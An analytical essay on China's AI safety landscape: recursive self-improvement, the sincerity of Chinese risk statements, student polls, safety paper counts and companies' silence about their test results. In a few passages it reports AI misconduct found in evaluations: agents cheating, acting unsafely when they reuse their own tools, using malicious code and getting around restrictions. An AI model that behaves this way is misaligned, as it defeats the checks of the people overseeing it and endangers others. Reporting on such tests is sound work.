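In a Bloomberg column reprinted in Newsday, Catherine Thorbecke credits Zilan Qian with the view that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than it looks from the West. Qian is more careful in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, arguing that American laboratories expect AI to write the code and run the experiments that produce its successor, while many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that act in the physical world and learn from the results.

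Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, for example, describes three stages, in which AI interacts first with people, then with the virtual world, and finally with the physical world through a body. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that a model trained on a fixed dataset can only learn what people have already expressed. Qian thinks this theory is attractive in China because the country is short of chips but has plenty of factories and robots. She also expects this kind of self-improvement to be much slower than the American kind, because a robot has to wait for a cup to fall, while a program can run thousands of simulations in the same time.

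But she points out that Chinese companies also automate programming, because it saves money whatever they believe about AGI. They have no reason to call this recursive self-improvement, so analysts who search Chinese documents for that phrase will miss the work.

One of her two examples is MiniMax, which claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. How much this speeds up development depends on how much of the work is programming. If programming takes 40% of the time needed to develop a model and AI cuts that time by 80%, development takes 68% as long as before, making it about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did all the programming instantly, development would be only 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to try and wait for chips to run the experiments. Chinese companies have fewer chips, so they would reach this limit sooner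 than American ones.

Her other example is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. In September 2025 it described a "self-evolving closed loop" that records how its agents use tools and trains models on the records. It also said its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Whether any of them improve on designs already in use matters more than how many there are. The loop would be recursive only if the new designs improved the system that produced them.

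*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists several ways AI systems take part in their own improvement, ranging from revising their own answers, to training on data they generate, to conducting AI research. The institute's recordings are an example of generated training data, and its search for designs is a form of AI research. MiniMax's code may not fit either category if people decide what the code is for.

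DeepSeek provides a better test of Qian's argument because its engineers published the details. Their paper on computing infrastructure describes how agents build training environments for other agents. An analyst looking only for announcements about self-improvement could easily have missed this description.

But her point about vocabulary is becoming less true. Wu has called self-improvement a stage on the way to superintelligence, Liang Wenfeng reportedly included it in DeepSeek's plans, and TC260 warned about it in September. In June, the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* described Chinese developers as trying to close a gap in self-improving AI.

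Qian makes a good case that Chinese laboratories do the same kind of work as American ones under other names, but her examples do not establish how much progress the Chinese laboratories have made. Outsiders could judge that only if they knew how much each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

### Results that would change minds

DeepSeek's cheating agents and Kimi K3 give Xu reason to think that some of the risks Americans describe already exist in China. Every agent in the Shanghai tests failed to complete an attack across two networks. If a Chinese model completed that attack, Xu could no longer say that Chinese AI was too weak to be dangerous.

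Yao and the other scientists would have less reason to worry if newer, more capable models kept to their limits more reliably than older ones in tests that the models could not recognise as tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no failures in the memory experiment, which is slight evidence of this. But when the same model reused tools it had made earlier, it acted unsafely in 40% of cases, and a safety reminder made no difference.

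Regulators who think the risk is governable need better results than a reminder produced. They could repeat the GitHub experiment with measures that Framework 3.0 recommends, such as narrow permissions and human approval for risky steps. Their confidence would be much better justified if Chinese agents then used malicious code in 1% of cases instead of 60% or more, and could not get around the restrictions. If the agents did get around the restrictions, more guidance of the same kind would not be enough.

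Zhu would have to reconsider if an agent built on a language model pursued one goal for months in settings its training had not covered.

The most useful test of self-improvement would be for a developer to give two teams the same chips and the same goal, let only one of them use AI, and repeat the comparison with each new model. If the AI-assisted team's advantage kept growing, TC260's "self-accelerating trend", which is now a judgement, would be supported by measurement. Outsiders could not run this experiment because they have neither the unreleased models nor enough chips.

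## How far public statements show what is believed and done

On 11 July 2026 Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Zhipu (Z.ai), wrote to staff that the company planned to commit resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan (about $1.5 billion), to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) takes the letter as a sign that Zhipu really is expanding its work on extreme risks now that it has stronger models and more money.

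But the letter followed a volatile week for Zhipu's shares and came amid a share sale that raised about $4 billion. Tang also had to justify putting long-term research ahead of quick revenue. He may believe what he wrote, but he would have had reason to write much the same letter even if he didn't. Since 2023, observers have had the same difficulty judging whether Chinese statements about AI risk are sincere.

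### Lao Mein's doubts

In April 2023, soon after the CAC published its draft rules for generative AI, a Chinese writer using the name Lao Mein argued on an internet forum that foreigners were misreading them. Some forum members hoped the rules meant that Beijing would accept a treaty to limit AI, but Lao Mein called them public relations, a list of feel-good statements that nobody in China was talking about. Even if strictly enforced, Lao Mein argued, the rules would only regulate data and training, and a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without offering to give up nuclear weapons. Lao Mein considered papers by Chinese scientists no better as evidence, saying that the scientists had learned which phrases Western journals like.

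In a follow-up, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them foreigners, and that fewer than 10 worked on technical alignment. The founder of the one alignment group mentioned in the first post was funding it himself, and he confirmed in the discussion that a lack of money was slowing the work.

Lao Mein's colleagues found the danger from AI interesting and did not deny it. They said they might change jobs if a company working on it paid well, then went back to what they were doing. Lao Mein concluded that people in China take a field seriously only once it has well-paid technical jobs. Lao Mein expected that researchers would then tell their friends, the subject would gain prestige, and experts would persuade officials, and thought that ten graduates doing alignment research in Shanghai would achieve more than ten foreigners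 trying to build a community in Beijing.

This was one person's view from inside Chinese technology companies, and the numbers were guesses. Lao Mein also wanted to move into AI safety and was thinking of applying for funding, and so had a personal interest in the conclusion that someone should pay for such jobs. One reader complained that the first post cited no Chinese newspapers or other sources. Another, who had lived in China until 2015, replied that their recent interview with a Chinese magazine about AI safety had drawn more than 100,000 views and only positive comments.

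A better objection was that party leaders' motives may not matter. If they limit AI because they fear for political stability, the limit still holds, and they might welcome an American limit too. Lao Mein answered that China wants to win, so stopping while behind would mean losing. Someone then asked why the regulator had proposed rules that would make large models harder to train.

A critic of the follow-up thought it contradicted itself, because Lao Mein described Chinese leaders as people who think like engineers and take ideas seriously, yet expected them to dismiss a reasoned warning from an American president. Lao Mein replied that Chinese leaders listen mainly to Chinese experts, and that those experts were not worried. Soon afterwards, another reader noted that some prominent Chinese figures had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

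Later events fit Lao Mein's account least well on this point. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan used their prestige to support AI safety before the field offered many jobs, and officials included loss of control in the 2024 framework. Scientists and officials did not need the field to pay well to take the danger seriously, though companies may be different.

### The evidence that views have changed

Concordia AI has made the opposing case most persistently. Its founder, Brian Tse, wrote "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." for Time. *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, lists the article alongside the group's reports.

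Concordia AI promotes cooperation between the two countries, but it also publishes findings that do not help its case. In October 2023 it described Chinese laboratories as largely passive in governing frontier risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse of frontier models were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, work from Chinese documents, data and fieldwork. Matt Sheehan's 2024 account of changing Chinese views draws on senior scientists and party texts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in June that Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk had become more concrete, and that the emphasis on putting AI to use had grown after DeepSeek released R1. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, saw obstacles to China's safety association turning its ambition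 into influence. These researchers study the people closest to policy, who are also the most likely to have heard the arguments, whereas Lao Mein was describing an ordinary office.

A ranking of risks is better evidence of belief than a warning, because whoever writes it has to decide which risks matter less. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon. The think tank seems to believe sincerely in the danger but to see it as distant. Shortly afterwards, following a study session of the top leadership, state media mentioned loss of control, according to *AI Safety in China #25*.

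*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contains different impressions from visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Graylin writes that contacts close to the regulators understood "safety" as security and control of information. He says companies treated safety as a compliance matter and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Paul Triolo recounts a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

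Both men may be right if Xi's concern had not yet reached the companies. Graylin also thought that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support in Beijing, but about two months after the conference, TC260's Framework 3.0 described models evading control. His contacts probably told him more about what regulators checked each day than about what they would publish next. Those daily checks are heavily political, as Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26* points out in reply to Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had argued that China cares about the same risks as Americans.

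### What students and the public think

Ordinary people have less reason than officials to repeat an official position, but their opinions in a poll may never affect what a company does. Corvino and Li conducted the most detailed Chinese poll from 18 to 20 April 2024, surveying 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. The table compares the students' answers with American polls by Ipsos, Harris-MITRE, Monmouth, YouGov and Rethink Priorities. The polls worded their questions differently, so only large gaps mean much.

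| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 35% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 55% to 82% |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% |
| AI's place among possible causes of extinction | Last | Last |

In the last row, the students thought misaligned AI was less likely to wipe out humanity than nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change or pandemics. Americans also put AI last, so this doesn't show that the Chinese students were unusually complacent. The two groups differ in the row above, where the students chose the most worrying of several risks from AI itself. Even there, more students put existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance.

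Surveillance ranked first, which suggests that the students were not simply giving approved answers, even though they were paid through WeChat accounts. Support for regulation is harder to interpret. A reader asked what share of Chinese respondents would want the government to regulate anything at all, and the survey's author knew of no Chinese poll that had asked. If the usual figure is 80%, a figure of 85% for AI would be very little evidence of how respondents view AI in particular.

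Corvino and Li could not say how far their students resemble other Chinese people, but the two groups do at least share a general optimism about AI. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Inferential Gap's May 2026 essay cites a newer figure of 83%, compared with 42% in the United States, and suggests two reasons: decades in which technology advanced as incomes rose, and media that seldom dwell on accidents that might unsettle people.

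None of these polls covers the people who train frontier models. The early 2023 survey on strong AI comes closest, since most of its respondents were students and scholars in AI-related fields. About three quarters thought strong AI was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. They answered before they had much chance to see GPT-4, and before they had seen an AI agent attack another company.

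### Papers, posts and money

In May 2024, Concordia AI reported that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Eleven groups wrote a substantial share of them. This is hard to reconcile with Lao Mein's figure of fewer than ten people a year earlier, unless the two were counting different things.

Lao Mein counted jobs, while Concordia counted papers, many of which were presumably written by people who mostly worked on something else. Fu Jie, the interpretability researcher, spent less than 30% of his time on safety, so thirty researchers like him would do less safety work than nine full-time staff.

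The count also depends on what qualifies as safety. Concordia's 2024 examples include making models forget dangerous material, studying how criminals might misuse AI in biology and chemistry, and testing models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Only the last of these deals directly with loss of control. In 2023 Concordia had included training models on human feedback, which companies need anyway to make a chatbot that customers will use. The figure of fifteen papers a month shows that safety research exists and is growing, but not how much of it concerns loss of control. *AI Safety in China #25* reports that more recent Chinese papers include work on deception by agents.

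Safety research had little funding relative to the number of papers published. Sixth Tone reported in January 2024, citing Concordia, that China had not yet made a major state investment in the field, either through its main science foundation or through government plans. A grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI had appeared the month before, and some cities' plans for large models called for research on aligning AGI with human intentions. Like Lao Mein, Fu saw weak career incentives for safety work. He said people needed to know that it would not hold back their careers, and that his own work did not guarantee a reward.

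Inferential Gap makes a similar argument about companies. In America and Britain, philanthropists paid for research groups that trained people the laboratories wanted to hire, so a developer with a poor safety record could lose recruits as well as its reputation. Chinese companies face no comparable pressure from staff or campaigners. The newsletter rejects the idea that Chinese culture is careless about safety, citing the country's record in aviation and nuclear power.

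Several of Graylin's contacts offered another explanation, that American chip restrictions leave companies with less computing power for testing. They had an interest in saying so because they wanted the restrictions lifted, but large evaluations do use chips that a company could otherwise use for training. A chip shortage does not explain why companies publish so little, since writing a safety policy or reporting a finished test needs no chips.

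There are signs of more spending. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. The department's importance will depend on how many people it employs and whether they can delay a launch. Tang's ten billion yuan would be more than a third of what Zhipu raised in the share sale. If Zhipu spent it within two years, interpretability would become one of the company's main activities. Spread over ten years, it would come to about $150 million a year. Inferential Gap suggests checking whether Zhipu starts hiring substantially for interpretability, since the company could not spend that much on research without recruiting researchers.

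Zhipu's record is a reason to check whether companies do what they say. Zhipu advertises its signature of the Seoul commitments in its share prospectus, yet an independent tracker found no evidence that it had acted in any of their five main areas by the February 2025 deadline. Tang co-wrote a paper on superalignment that year, but it set out a conceptual framework rather than tested methods.

### What companies have held back

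The draft rules soon affected when companies released products, so Lao Mein was wrong to dismiss them as only public relations. CNA reports that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished writing the rules, and that several released major products after the rules took effect in August. By waiting, companies that wanted to catch up with ChatGPT lost months of potential customers.

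Lao Mein was largely right about what the rules covered. They deal mainly with illegal and improper content in public services, so a developer could keep training a larger model all summer. The pause letter had asked for roughly the opposite, a halt to training but not to sales. The delay shows that the Chinese state can hold back a product and that companies obey, but it is not evidence that either feared losing control of an AI model.

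In August 2026 Zhipu held back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for more safety tests because the model was good at finding flaws in software. The company first offered it on its own services, where filters could catch harmful requests. Inferential Gap knows of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer openly staged a release because of safety concerns. Zhipu was concerned about criminals using the model rather than about the model escaping. Its announcement also indicated that the weights would follow two weeks after launch, which left little room for bad test results.

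Moonshot had also delayed releasing the weights of Kimi K3, by 11 days, but apparently to help its partners get the model running properly. From outside, the two delays look almost the same. Conduct is better evidence than words when the company gives something up by it, but an observer may still need the company's words to know why it acted.

A company with weak safeguards may still believe that AI is dangerous. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the podcast's host, who paid for his own trip, accepts that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. But he finds that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the gap, and that other American developers are much like Chinese ones. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years, and his AI company is one of those other developers.

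### How to read silence

In May 2026 Inferential Gap reviewed the latest technical documents from the leading Chinese developers and found no safety test results. A company might publish no results because it sees no danger, thinks the state should speak on such matters, or expects no benefit from publishing. Jeffrey Ding told Sixth Tone of another worry, that talking about safety could reveal how capable a company's models are.

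A developer's silence is stronger evidence that it does not test its models if most companies that do test publish the results. Suppose 50 of 100 developers test their models for loss of control. If 45 of them publish, 55 developers stay silent and only five of those have tested, so a silent developer has a 9% chance of having tested. If only ten publish, 90 stay silent and 40 of those have tested, so the chance is 44%, close to the 50% an observer would have assumed without knowing who had published.

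China seems closer to the second case. CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT leaves most company names out of the results. Developers take part through the industry alliance, and some might refuse if CAICT named them. So tests take place, but outsiders often cannot tell whose models were tested. CAICT's tests also do not prove that the companies run their own.

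Private conversations give some support to each explanation. Inferential Gap reports that staff at Chinese laboratories called catastrophes far-fetched, said that models were still too weak, or expected the government to step in if models became dangerous. Some were confident that it would because of its response to Covid. The paper describes these answers as mostly instinctive, from people who work exhausting hours and have had no time to consider the question. If so, patient argument might change some minds. Its author wants Chinese companies to do more and thinks that recognising progress encourages it, which may also have made this interpretation more hopeful.

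Each explanation predicts something different about what a company has in its files and what would persuade it to publish.

| Reason for silence | What the company would have | What would make it publish |
|---|---|---|
| It sees no serious risk | Few or no tests for loss of control | An accident with its own model |
| It leaves the subject to the state | Results that it has given to regulators | Official permission or an order |
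| Publishing brings no reward | Results that it keeps to itself | A customer, journal or foreign law that asks for them |

DeepSeek added safety information to its R1 paper for *Nature*'s reviewers. This fits the third row if the company had run the tests before it released the model. If it ran them only after hearing from the reviewers, it may not have thought them necessary. Zhipu's decision to take down its list of software flaws and use state databases instead fits the second row better, at least for that kind of information.

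European law offers a larger test of whether Chinese companies check their models for loss of control. The European Union was due to begin enforcing its requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models in August 2026, and Inferential Gap predicted that several Chinese companies would hurry to comply. A company that handed over detailed results on loss of control within days would almost certainly have had them already. One that took months, or withdrew its model from Europe, would seem more likely never to have run the tests, though a company that withdrew might only have decided that the European market was not worth the trouble.

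Stock market filings are also useful evidence, because a company can get into trouble for misleading its investors. Zhipu and MiniMax have both had to describe their risks in listing documents, and later filings will show whether they budget for addressing loss of control or only mention it. The most useful evidence of belief would be an anonymous survey that asked engineers at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and their American rivals the same questions. If the Chinese engineers were as worried as the Americans, something other than disbelief would have to explain the difference in what their companies publish.
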